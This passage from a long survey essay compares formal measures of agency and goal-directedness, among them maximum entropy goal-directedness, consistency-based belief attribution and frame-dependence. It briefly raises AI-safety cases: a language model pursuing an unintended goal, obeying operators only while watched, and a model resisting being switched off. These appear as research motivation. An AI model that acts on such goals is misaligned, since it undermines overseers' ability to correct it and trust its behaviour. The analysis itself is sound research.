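| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

A score of 37.8 means that the agent's behaviour is typically about 26 quadrillion times more probable if it is pursuing the reward than if it is moving at random. At 16.8, it is about 20 million times more probable. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing number of policies that do well. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

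The score rises again at four squares, which the paper doesn't discuss. The rise may be real. In a deterministic environment, the MEG of an optimal policy is −ln of the fraction of action sequences that are optimal. An extra goal square creates new ways to do well, but if it is closer to the start, it also raises the maximum reward, so routes that were optimal no longer are. The number of optimal sequences can therefore fall as the goal grows, which raises MEG. Alternatively, the program may have stopped early, since β has no finite best value for an optimal policy.

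The top row shows that the unknown-utility figures are lower bounds. If the network can represent the true reward, the best score over all its utility functions must be at least 37.8, but the search found only 34.3.

With larger goals, the unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy consistently heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's route better than the true reward does, although the policy was optimal for a four-square goal. This is a warning for anyone looking for misaligned goals, because the best-fitting utility function can differ from the one that produced the policy even when nothing has gone wrong.

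Conversely, a check against the intended goal can miss something else that attracts the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards it. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short but one had a useless key on it, and the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. The goal of reaching the square doesn't explain this preference, since both routes serve it equally well. A search over utility functions that included the key might have found the preference, but they compared the model with optimal policies and did not compute MEG.

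The second CliffWorld experiment used policies that are optimal except for a fixed share of random moves.

| Random moves | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should. But the known-utility score is surprisingly low even with 10 per cent random moves, given that it is 37.8 for the optimal policy with a one-square goal. Randomness alone can't explain this. If the agent has four possible moves, making 10 per cent of its moves random reduces predictability by only about a quarter, and the unknown-utility score falls by about the same proportion.

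Part of the reason is probably how MEG models mistakes. Under MEG, an agent makes small mistakes more often than ones that lose a lot of utility, but these policies are as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move. Measured against the true reward, they therefore look like much less competent agents. The neural network can find a utility function under which the same mistakes lose less utility. It is unclear whether this explains the whole drop, and the two experiments may also have differed in their settings.

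The small rise at 90 per cent may occur because the measure has no sign, so a policy that does slightly worse than chance also gets a positive score. A policy that makes mostly random moves but still drifts towards the goal might fall off the cliff more often than a completely random one.

MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and expected that computing MEG might be intractable for large systems. Nobody appears to have published a MEG score for a large neural network.

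### A missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard give three cases in which they think the definition fails. In each, random behaviour and optimal behaviour are the same. They also argue more generally that goal-directedness has no objective measure.

In the first case, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, and MEG is 0 even if the mouse always moves right. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this holds whenever a system's decisions can't affect a utility function. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random policy that attains it is the uniform one, so the best prediction is chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude instead that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence, because every strategy is then optimal.

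Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available in this grid, so all behaviours are *equally* goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true but harmless, since none of them is goal-directed towards it at all. It would matter only if we divided each score by the maximum, which here would mean dividing zero by zero.

The missing cheese can make MEG too strict. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid seems to want cheese, but it scores the same as a mouse that doesn't want any. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score can reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals. The observer has to put cheese in the grid to find out whether the mouse wants it.

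In the second case, a stone that can't move takes the mouse's place. If the stone has only one action, the maximum score is ln 1, which is 0. If the modeller instead gives it four "actions" that have no effect, the zero-influence result applies and the score is again 0. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that the zero-influence result may already cover the stone.

In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 however one draws the causal graph, because every policy has the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the answer depends on how one formalises the situation. The theorem as stated covers graphs in which no causal path leads from the decision to the utility, and a modeller could well draw a path from the mouse's choice through its position to its fate. But the proof needs only that every policy has the same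 expected utility, so the result holds for that graph too.

However, the case becomes a real difficulty with a small change. Suppose that going left leads to the black hole with certainty and going right leads there with a probability of 99.9999 per cent. Because MEG is scale invariant, the size of the difference doesn't count. A mouse that always goes left now follows the only optimal policy for reaching the black hole and scores the full 0.69, although its choice hardly affects what happens to it. MEG jumps from 0 to its maximum as soon as the system has any influence. An observer's answer can therefore depend heavily on whether they treat a tiny influence as zero, and to that extent Rajcic and Søgaard are right about the formalisation.

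### Wanting and being able

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), a group that includes one of MEG's authors, make a more damaging criticism in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They argue that MEG and most earlier measures confuse goal-directedness with capability. MEG for a known goal depends only on expected utility, so if a clumsy mouse that tries its hardest and a skilled mouse that makes little effort both reach the cheese 80 per cent of the time, both score 0.19.

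Everitt and colleagues compare a system's performance with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance at its level of capability − random performance).

In one of their tasks, a language model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. They first test how accurately the model can estimate a single block's height, then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured that well throughout. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17, and the model's actual towers 16. The model scores ½ because it achieves half of the simulated improvement over random towers. A model can score 1 without building the best tower, and one that does worse than chance gets a negative score.

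Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. The models often took too few measurements, even though they could estimate heights well when that was the whole task. This is evidence that a model can have a capability without fully using it. But researchers using this method must choose a goal in advance and list the abilities that goal requires, so unlike the unknown-utility version of MEG, it can't be used to look for a goal that nobody intended.

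Missing or mistaken information causes a similar problem. A mouse with no sense of smell can only guess where the cheese is, so every policy does equally well and its MEG is 0, however much it wants the cheese. A mouse that mistakes the smell of cheese for the smell of a cat, and always runs the other way, scores 0.69, or −0.69 with the sign added. To tell the first mouse from one that is indifferent to cheese, or the second from one that dislikes it, an observer has to work out what the mouse believes as well as what it wants.

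## Attributing beliefs as well as goals by consistency

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, attribute beliefs and goals together. They hold that an observer can treat a system as an agent if the changes in its internal state are consistent with the system having beliefs, updating them correctly and acting optimally on them.

Consistency depends only on the machine and the proposed interpretation, so the interpretation doesn't have to predict the machine's behaviour better than a mechanical description does. This avoids Filan's objection that definitions based on useful prediction fail as soon as people have the source code. Biehl and Virgo even assume that the observer knows exactly how the machine works, which they admit is a strong assumption.

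Consistent beliefs can be false. A mouse that mistakes cheese for a cat and runs away may be reasoning properly from a wrong model of the world. The definition therefore ignores the system's real environment. It also ignores how the system was created, which Kenton and colleagues take into account.

### The two conditions

The system is a machine with an internal state m. At each step it produces an output ω(m), receives an input i and moves to a new state m′, possibly at random. To interpret it, the observer chooses a decision problem and a way of reading beliefs from the machine's states.

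The decision problem is a **partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP)**, which is a Markov decision process whose state the agent can't see. When the agent takes action a in hidden state h, the probability of moving to h′ and producing observation i is κ(h′, i | h, a). A reward r(h, a) defines the goal. Neither the hidden states nor the rewards need to exist physically.

An **interpretation map**, which Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) introduced in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, assigns a belief to each internal state. ψ(h | m) is the probability that a machine in state m gives to hidden state h. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

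1. **Correct updating.** If the machine receives an input i that its current belief allows, and moves from m to m′, the new belief must follow from Bayes' rule: ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ_h κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m) / P(i | m). The denominator is the probability of the input under the old belief.
2. **Optimal action.** ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where π* is the policy that maximises expected discounted reward given what the agent believes.

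### A robot mouse that keeps count

Suppose a piece of cheese lies on the left or the right of a box and stays there. At every step, a robot mouse chooses a side and then gets a reading from a smell sensor, which points to the correct side three times out of four. The robot scores 1 for each step on the cheese's side and 0 for each step on the other side, but it does not observe its score.

The robot stores a single whole number k, which starts at 0. It adds 1 when it reads "right" and subtracts 1 when it reads "left". It goes left if k is negative and right otherwise. Virgo and colleagues used such a counter, without the actions, as an example of a machine with beliefs. Each value of k corresponds to a belief that the cheese is on the right with probability 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ).

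| k | Belief that the cheese is on the right | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10% | Left |
| −1 | 25% | Left |
| 0 | 50% | Right (either is equally good) |
| 1 | 75% | Right |
| 2 | 90% | Right |

To check the first condition, start at k = 1. After another reading of "right", Bayes' rule gives

(¾ × ¾) / (¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼) = 9/10,

which is the belief assigned to k = 2. After a reading of "left" it gives

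(¾ × ¼) / (¾ × ¼ + ¼ × ¾) = ½,

which is the belief assigned to k = 0. The other states work the same way, because every reading multiplies or divides the odds by 3. The second condition holds because the robot's moves affect neither the cheese nor the readings, so it can do no better than go to the more probable side.

The robot therefore counts as an agent, although it only adds, subtracts and checks a sign. It never compares options, so it isn't an optimizer under the internal-search definition. But Biehl and Virgo's definition depends on a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. A robot that keeps count but goes right whatever the count behaves the same as a wind-up toy that always goes right. If the toy has only one internal state, an observer can attribute changing beliefs to this robot but not to the toy.

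Biehl and Virgo's example, adapted from a problem Edward Sondik published in 1978, also has two hidden states. As printed, it meets the first condition but not the second. When the machine is certain of hidden state 1, it takes action 2, which earns 0, even though action 1 would earn 4. Always taking action 1 would earn about −0.9 per step in the long run, compared with about −1.7 for the printed policy. The mistake doesn't affect the definition, since anyone who has solved a POMDP can build a machine that stores the correct belief and outputs the best action.

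### Finite memory and noise

Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact updating, so it doesn't cover approximate reasoning. Suppose the robot's counter stops at 2, so that another reading of "right" leaves it there. Bayes' rule requires the belief to rise from 9/10 to 27/28, but the belief can't change because the state hasn't. The interpretation therefore fails, even though the robot will usually choose the same side as before.

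Noise limits the possible interpretations more severely. Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine can move from any state to any other under every input, a consistent interpretation must give all its states the same belief. This is because Bayes' rule allows only one new belief for a given starting state and input, whichever state the machine moves to. The result holds however unlikely each move is, so if the robot's counter had even a minute chance of jumping to any other value at each step, the robot would have to hold one unchanging belief about the cheese. Since π* gives one action for each belief, a noisy robot that sometimes goes left and sometimes right would have no consistent interpretation.

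### Reading beliefs and goals from behaviour alone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) drop the internal states in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They assume the observer knows the system's whole policy, including its responses to inputs it has never received, and look for decision problems that this policy solves optimally.

Their decision problem is a **teleo-environment**, which receives actions and emits observations and a success signal that the system can't see. The goal is to maximize the probability of at least one success. A system whose policy is optimal for a teleo-environment behaves as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted to succeed there. McGregor and colleagues call this combination of belief and goal a **normative-epistemic state**. It is a single object, and an observer can't easily separate its two parts. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast,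 usually takes the environment as known and infers only the goal.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), gives the proofs. It uses coinduction, the counterpart of mathematical induction for objects that never end. A coinductive definition describes an object by what it does next and what it then becomes, without the base case that an inductive definition builds up from, as the whole numbers build up from zero. A policy, for example, is something that produces an action with certain probabilities, takes in an observation and becomes another policy. An environment has the same form.

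Coinduction makes it possible to describe behaviour over an endless future without mentioning internal states. It also makes belief updating simple to express, because the updated belief is the attributed environment after one step. McGregor and colleagues say that they could have derived the same results without coinduction, so it adds clarity rather than extra theorems.

### Acting as if success has not happened yet

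Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't always give a belief that fits what an optimal system does next. McGregor and colleagues describe a system with a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first step and entering environment X. If it fails, it enters environment Y. It can't detect which has happened. Action A brings a second success in X, while action B brings a first success in Y.

Ordinary updating gives a 90 per cent belief in X, which favours A. But in X the system has already succeeded, and further successes add nothing. If the right action always works, B raises the chance of at least one success from 90 to 100 per cent, while A leaves it at 90. The optimal system therefore takes B, as if it were certain of being in Y. For the same reason, a castaway who doesn't know whether anyone heard a distress call should light a signal fire.

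**Value-laden filtering** is Bayesian updating on the action, the observation and the assumption that no success has occurred yet. This assumption comes from the goal, so the system needs no evidence for it. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the rest of the policy after any possible history is optimal for the environment updated in this way. If another continuation did better, a system could follow the original policy up to that point, then switch and do better overall, so the original policy would not have been optimal.

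The observer can also avoid the extra assumption by rewriting the problem so that success can happen only once. Ordinary updating then works. The system is 90 per cent sure that it is in X, but it has nothing left to gain there, so it takes B. Its behaviour is therefore consistent both with certainty that it is in Y and with 90 per cent confidence that it is in X.

### Limited cognition

Few real systems are optimal among all conceivable policies, so McGregor and colleagues also consider policies that are optimal within a restricted class, such as those that need only a fixed amount of memory. The updating theorem still holds if the class allows switching. A class allows switching if, for any two of its policies, it also contains one that follows the first up to a given history and then continues as the second would. Classes with limited memory generally fail this condition, because a policy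 needs memory to switch at the right moment.

Their simplest example is an absent-minded driver, who must turn off at the second of endlessly many identical exits but can't remember passing the first. If the driver turns off with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is (1 − p)p. This is highest at p = ½, so a driver without memory does best by tossing a coin at every exit, which succeeds one time in four. After the first exit, the best action in the updated problem is to turn off at the next one, but the driver tosses the coin again, so the updated belief no longer fits what the driver does.

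McGregor and colleagues construct a similar failure for machines with a larger fixed number of memory states. A system can thus pursue a goal as well as its memory allows even if the beliefs attributed to it do not update consistently. This seriously limits attributing beliefs by consistency, since every real machine has limited memory.

### How many interpretations one system has

A particular interpretation either fits a particular machine or does not. For example, a researcher who suspects that an internal state encodes a belief can check whether that state changes as Bayes' rule requires. Asking whether a machine has *any* consistent interpretation is much less informative.

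The robot mouse has infinitely many consistent interpretations. If the observer assumes the robot treats its sensor as 90 per cent reliable, the belief at k = 1 becomes 90 per cent instead of 75, and the robot's moves are still optimal. The same is true for any assumed reliability above one half. Consistency also doesn't determine whether the mouse that runs from the smell of cheese dislikes cheese or fears a cat. Both explanations describe the same decision problem, in which the smell shows where something is and being near it is bad, and they differ only in what the observer calls that thing.

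For any deterministic machine with a finite set of inputs, an observer can construct a problem for which the machine meets Biehl and Virgo's conditions. The observer makes the hidden state a copy of the machine's own state and rewards the machine for whatever it does in that state. The machine's beliefs are then always correct and its actions always optimal.

McGregor and colleagues prove a similar result for behaviour. For every deterministic policy, they construct a teleo-environment in which that policy is the only optimal one. At each step the environment gives a ¾ chance of success, as long as the system has done exactly what the policy prescribes. After any deviation, success becomes impossible. A policy that makes random choices can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of other policies and at least one of them must do at least as well. But every policy is optimal in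 an environment where success is impossible, so every system has at least a trivial interpretation.

They conclude that the theorem casts doubt on attempts, such as Orseau and colleagues', to distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour. The theorem does show that every deterministic system is optimal for some goal, so a test based on optimality can exclude such systems only by penalising complicated goals. But their conclusion is slightly too strong, because that penalty can still reject an environment that contains the whole policy.

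McGregor and colleagues see the variety of interpretations as a strength, since taking the intentional stance is a choice and an observer can take it in more than one way. They acknowledge that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. The framework has no way to rank the interpretations it allows, though they suspect that limits on cognition may eventually provide one.

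*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by separating trivial interpretations from the rest. It defines a good regulator as a system that can keep conditions acceptable indefinitely from some starting point, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The observer interprets each of the regulator's internal states as a belief that the world is in one of the states that can occur alongside it while regulation succeeds. If the heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, "on" is interpreted as the belief that the temperature is in that range. The paper proves that such beliefs always update consistently, so every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model of its environment. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) had proved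 a related result for controllers that can fully observe what they control.

Even a doorstop can be interpreted as having a belief. It has only one internal state, so it has only one belief, which never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's interpretation trivial because it doesn't depend on the doorstop's state. They think the difference lies in how closely a system is intertwined with its environment, and that many systems fall somewhere between the doorstop and the detective. They haven't defined a measure of this, so the theorem by itself doesn't establish where on that scale agency begins.

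## How far the answer depends on the observer's choices

The doorstop's unchanging belief belongs to a wider problem. Take any deterministic policy π and define the reward

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reward is 1 whenever an action matches the policy π and lower otherwise. Then π earns 1 at every step, and any other policy loses reward as soon as it departs from π. As with McGregor and colleagues' teleo-environments, every deterministic policy is therefore the only optimal one for some utility function. A reward of zero everywhere makes random policies optimal too. The **triviality problem** is that being optimal for some utility function doesn't distinguish a chess champion from a rock.

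The classical theorems about utility don't settle which goals an observer should attribute to an agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions, the agent has a utility function that is unique except for its scale and zero point. But that theorem takes the preferences as given, and an outside observer sees only behaviour. As McGregor and colleagues point out, an observer can't infer preferences from choices without knowing the agent's beliefs, or infer beliefs from choices without knowing something about the preferences. The goals that fit a single policy can therefore differ in much more than scale.

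Every outside definition therefore has to restrict goals, variables or priors. A simple count suggests that this restriction only partly determines whether a system qualifies as an agent. Suppose a system chooses among four actions in each of ten unrelated situations, which allows about a million deterministic policies. If the observer admits a hundred goals, each with one optimal policy, at most a hundred policies can pass, or about one in ten thousand. If the observer also admits every goal of the form "follow exactly this policy", all million pass. The choice of goals therefore fixes how many policies count as agents before anyone has watched a system. With the hundred goals, though, whether a particular system passes still depends on what it does. A short list of goals makes passing more informative, but an agent whose goal isn't on the list will probably fail.

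### Goals, targets and actions

In the agents-and-devices scheme of Orseau and colleagues, the observer supplies the list of goals, and lengthening that list can change the verdict on simple behaviour more easily than on complicated behaviour. In the earlier ten-step example with four candidate goals, the odds for "agent" were 6.5 to 1 when all the steps happened in one context and almost 2,300 to 1 when the route passed through five. If the observer had started with 1,000 equally likely goals, the right goal's weight would have been 1/1,000 instead of 1/4, and the odds would have been 250 times lower, provided the other goals still contributed almost nothing. The system would then be classified as a device in the one-context case, by 38 to 1, but still as an agent in the five-context case, by 9 to 1.

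Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) excludes trivial goals by restricting the target variables, which are the variables the utility function may depend on. This doesn't work if the targets include both the system's own actions and whatever it observed before taking them. The utility function can then reward exactly the action the policy prescribes, and, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Suppose a language model always outputs the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000. Its MEG towards its own text is ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats, per token, even if the text is gibberish.

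As a remedy, MacDermott and colleagues propose defining the utility function over, for example, the states of the environment and leaving the actions out. This isn't always enough, because states can record actions. In a grid without wind, the list of squares a mouse has visited shows every move it made, so a utility function over the whole list can reward any route.

Fixed rewards for single squares are more restrictive. Suppose a mouse runs clockwise round a block of four squares forever. A reward for being in the block fits this behaviour, but it fits running anticlockwise equally well. No other fixed rewards of this kind can do better, because both directions pass through the same squares. With four possible moves, the mouse scores 0.69 per step. If the utility function can depend on the whole route, "run clockwise" is allowed as a goal and the score doubles to 1.39, the maximum.

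The score also depends on which actions the observer counts as possible. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 if the observer counts two possible moves and 1.39 if the observer counts four, only one of which is best. Where the system spends its time matters too. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment.

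### Variables in a causal graph

Kenton and colleagues' algorithms require a modeller to specify which variables are mechanisms, and MacDermott and colleagues show that this choice alone can determine whether the algorithms find an agent. In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right, moves, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. The causal model is essentially the same however the modeller labels the cheese's location. If the modeller treats the location as an ordinary variable, the arrow from it to the mouse's move means only that the mouse perceives the cheese, and the algorithm finds no agent. If the modeller labels the location a mechanism, the mouse's response to it counts as a change of decision rule, and the algorithm finds an agent.

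Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that last across all trials from changes that affect only one. This gives some guidance, but the label then depends on what the modeller counts as a trial. Suppose someone moves the cheese every hour and the mouse looks for it every minute. The location changes with every trial if a trial lasts an hour, but stays the same across many trials if it lasts a minute.

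Leaving variables out also changes the labels. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer somebody builds from it, and whether the reading is correct.

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| No blueprint | – | Decision | Utility |
| No correct reading | Decision | Utility | – |

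In general, if a modeller omits a utility, the variables that directly cause it look like utilities, and if they omit a decision, its direct effects look like decisions. Kenton and colleagues don't regard this as a contradiction, because each label makes sense for the question the modeller asked. For example, somebody did decide what kind of thermometer to make, and the designer did want the blueprint to produce a particular kind.

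All three models also contain exactly one agent, so they differ in that agent's decision and goal. A model containing only the thermometer would have no agent, because there would be nothing to adapt to. The more practical danger is that an observer who leaves a system's goal out of the model will mistake a means to that goal for the goal itself, and the algorithm's output won't reveal the mistake.

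### Four properties of agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency is always relative to choices like these. They start from a definition by the cognitive scientists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in which an agent is a distinct individual, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. In their view, an observer has to make a choice about each property before judging whether a system has it. They call the four choices together a **reference frame**.

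To treat something as an individual, the observer must draw a boundary around it. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, the boundary around a learning program built on a neural network could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The computer scientist Nan Jiang showed in 2019 that even the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary lies.

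A bird flapping its wings is the source of its action, whereas a wall hit by a wrecking ball falls because of energy from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues use causal models to test whether something is the source of an action, and they cite Kenton and colleagues' statement that the result depends on the variables in the model.

Defining agency as having a goal runs into the triviality problem, because an observer can attribute a goal to almost anything. The observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule out these goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

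An earlier theorem by Abel and others shows that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour the observer considers meaningful. For example, a policy that maps observations to actions adapts in the sense that it does different things when it receives different observations, but it can also be seen as a fixed rule because it does the same thing every time it receives the same observation.

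Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. The argument establishes that an observer has to make these choices, but it gives less support to their claim that the choices are arbitrary. An observer could draw a boundary around half a mouse and half a piece of cheese, but would learn very little from it. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that Dennett's view could become a rule for choosing frames by their power to predict or explain, and if such a rule works, the choice isn't arbitrary.

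*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It proposes instead that a system can be an agent only if its internal rule for transforming inputs changes with its own past activity. A system that only responds to inputs, or remembers them according to a fixed rule, doesn't meet this condition.

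However, this condition also needs a frame. A network that keeps learning changes its weights, so its rule appears to change. But an observer who counts the weights as memory can describe the same network as applying one fixed update rule to a changing memory. The paper's classes can also separate very similar devices. It puts classical on/off thermostats in the class without memory, but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch the heating fully on or off, in a class with memory.

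### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself. Their argument relies on the granularity of goals and on what happens when agents influence one another, as well as on the unusual mouse-and-cheese cases they raise against MEG.

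An observer can always add another condition to a goal. A tennis player may want to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within an hour. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only the protein in it, and may want it now or later. Experiments can separate many of these candidates, for instance by offering the mouse cheddar and mozzarella together. But even after a hundred such tests, infinitely many goals would fit all the results and still differ in untested situations.

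Some differences are even harder to detect from outside. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes a jar holds seven biscuits but has no belief that this number squared is 49, although both beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances. Their framework can't distinguish the two beliefs. They suspect doing so would require an account of how the system processes information, and that processing also shapes its delays and errors.

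Granularity is a serious obstacle to saying exactly what a system's goal is, but less of an obstacle to saying that it has one. Orseau and colleagues' method can give strong evidence that something is an agent while several goals remain possible. In a grid where all the cheese is cheddar, a mouse that wants cheddar and a mouse that wants any cheese will both score highly for "wants cheese". For AI safety, though, an extra condition in the goal may matter most, as in the difference between "obey the operators" and "obey the operators while they are watching".

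The argument from mutual influence uses two mice. Both can smell the cheese, each sees what the other decides, and they move at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a loop. The standard calculation works through the graph from causes to effects, so it fails when there is a loop. Game-theoretic methods can replace it, but the observer then has to assume that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. That can mean reasoning about what the first mouse thinks the second mouse thinks, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable to model.

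The loop comes partly from the example's setup. Two mice that move simultaneously can't each see the other's move before making their own. If each instead sees the other's previous move, the graph runs forwards in time and the loop disappears. An observer could then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings and compute the first one's MEG, bluffs included. The score would apply only to its behaviour towards that opponent, and the observer would have to decide whether the opponent keeps its habits when the first mouse changes policy, which adds another choice to the frame. But a quantity can be hard to compute and still be objective. Chess, for example, has a definite result under perfect play, even though nobody has computed it.

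Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study goal-directed behaviour in realistic simulations with many agents, recording features such as persistence without assuming that the agents have internal goals. This could be useful for safety testing, but the results would still depend on the observer's choices, since someone has to design the simulation and decide what counts as persistence. Rajcic and Søgaard also grant that people's use of AI systems keeps changing, so a simulation that is realistic now may not stay realistic.

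### Relative measures and better frames

Many proponents of outside definitions accept that agency is relative. Orseau and colleagues call theirs "a relative definition of agency" in the paper's title, and say that the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can apply each kind of description. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* holds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. A commenter replied that the same is true of whether a thing belongs to any category. That may be so, but how much the observer's choices change the answer still matters. Sensible ways of weighing a mouse agree to within a gram or so, but its measured goal-directedness can be zero or the maximum depending on which sensible method the observer picks.

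A relative measure can still be objective once its frame of reference is fixed. A train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and everyone who measures against the track gets the same speed. Similarly, everyone who uses the same goal, actions and environment will get a MEG of 0.19 for the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. This is compatible with Rajcic and Søgaard's view of a score as a relation between a system and a model. They don't reject the measures outright, as long as researchers state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate.

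The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while only partial equivalents exist for agency. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem on pseudo-terminal goals relates the scores for two sets of target variables. Jørgensen and colleagues showed when a single-agent diagram faithfully summarizes a diagram with two agents. Beyond such results, research groups that choose different frames have no general way to compare their findings.

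The best reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that some frames predict better than others, and observers can't choose which ones do. "The mouse wants cheese" predicts where the mouse will go when someone moves the cheese. "The mouse wants to make exactly the moves it makes" predicts nothing in a new situation, because the observer can't specify the goal until the mouse has moved. An observer can compare the two goals by fitting each to some situations and using it to predict behaviour in the rest. The trivial goal fits the first set perfectly but does no better than chance on the second.

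This is close to Dennett's own position, and it deals with the most absurd goals without ruling them out in advance. The answer still depends partly on the observer, because the most useful description depends on how much the observer can compute and what they want to predict. An engineer who needs to predict the exact next token will choose a different description from a regulator who wants to know whether a model will resist being switched off.

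### Search also needs an interpreter

Whether a network meets the internal-search definition may also depend on the observer's choices, even though a network presumably either runs a search or doesn't. A trained network has no labels that mark one group of neurons as the options and another as the objective. A researcher has to identify them, and more than one description may fit.

Some game-playing networks output an estimated score for every available action, and a line of code then picks the highest. Researchers might describe this as a search over a dozen options with a represented objective, or as a stored response followed by a comparison. Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't set a minimum number of options or say how much evaluation a search must involve. The answer also depends on where researchers draw the system's boundary. The chess engine Leela certainly contains a search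 if the system includes the tree-search program that people wrote for it. If the system is the network alone, researchers have to decide whether the look-ahead they found inside it is enough to count as a search.

The triviality problem also arises for represented objectives. With a complicated enough decoder, a researcher can read almost any function of the input from a large network's activity. The researcher therefore has to restrict the decoder, for instance to weighted sums, much as an outside observer has to restrict the goals they consider.

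A decoder can also be too weak to read information that is present. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard took this as evidence that goals aren't directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. But the weights determine what each network does, so running it on examples from both tasks should usually show which it had learned. The weights probably contained the information in a form the classifiers couldn't read, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations may explain the result.

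Their other objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse can learn to search for cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow. Someone who examined its brain would find "yellow". Whether its goal is cheese or yellow things would then depend on its surroundings or its past.

Looking inside a system leaves the observer less freedom in how to interpret it. An outside description only has to fit what the system does, while an internal description also has to fit the steps in between. Researchers can test an internal description by intervening on those steps. If they alter the supposed objective, for example, the search should settle on a different option. The look-ahead in Leela passed a test of this kind, since disturbing it made the network's choices worse. An interpretation that survives many such tests is hard to dismiss as just one way of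 seeing the system.

Evidence from inside a network could also help an outside observer choose a frame. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that researchers who could reverse-engineer a network might infer which variables it is directed towards instead of guessing them. They also hoped to apply MEG to utility functions that take the network's hidden states as input. In 2024, however, they thought methods for reverse-engineering networks were still at an early stage and measuring behaviour was more tractable.

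## Whether a trained model adapts on its own or only when retrained

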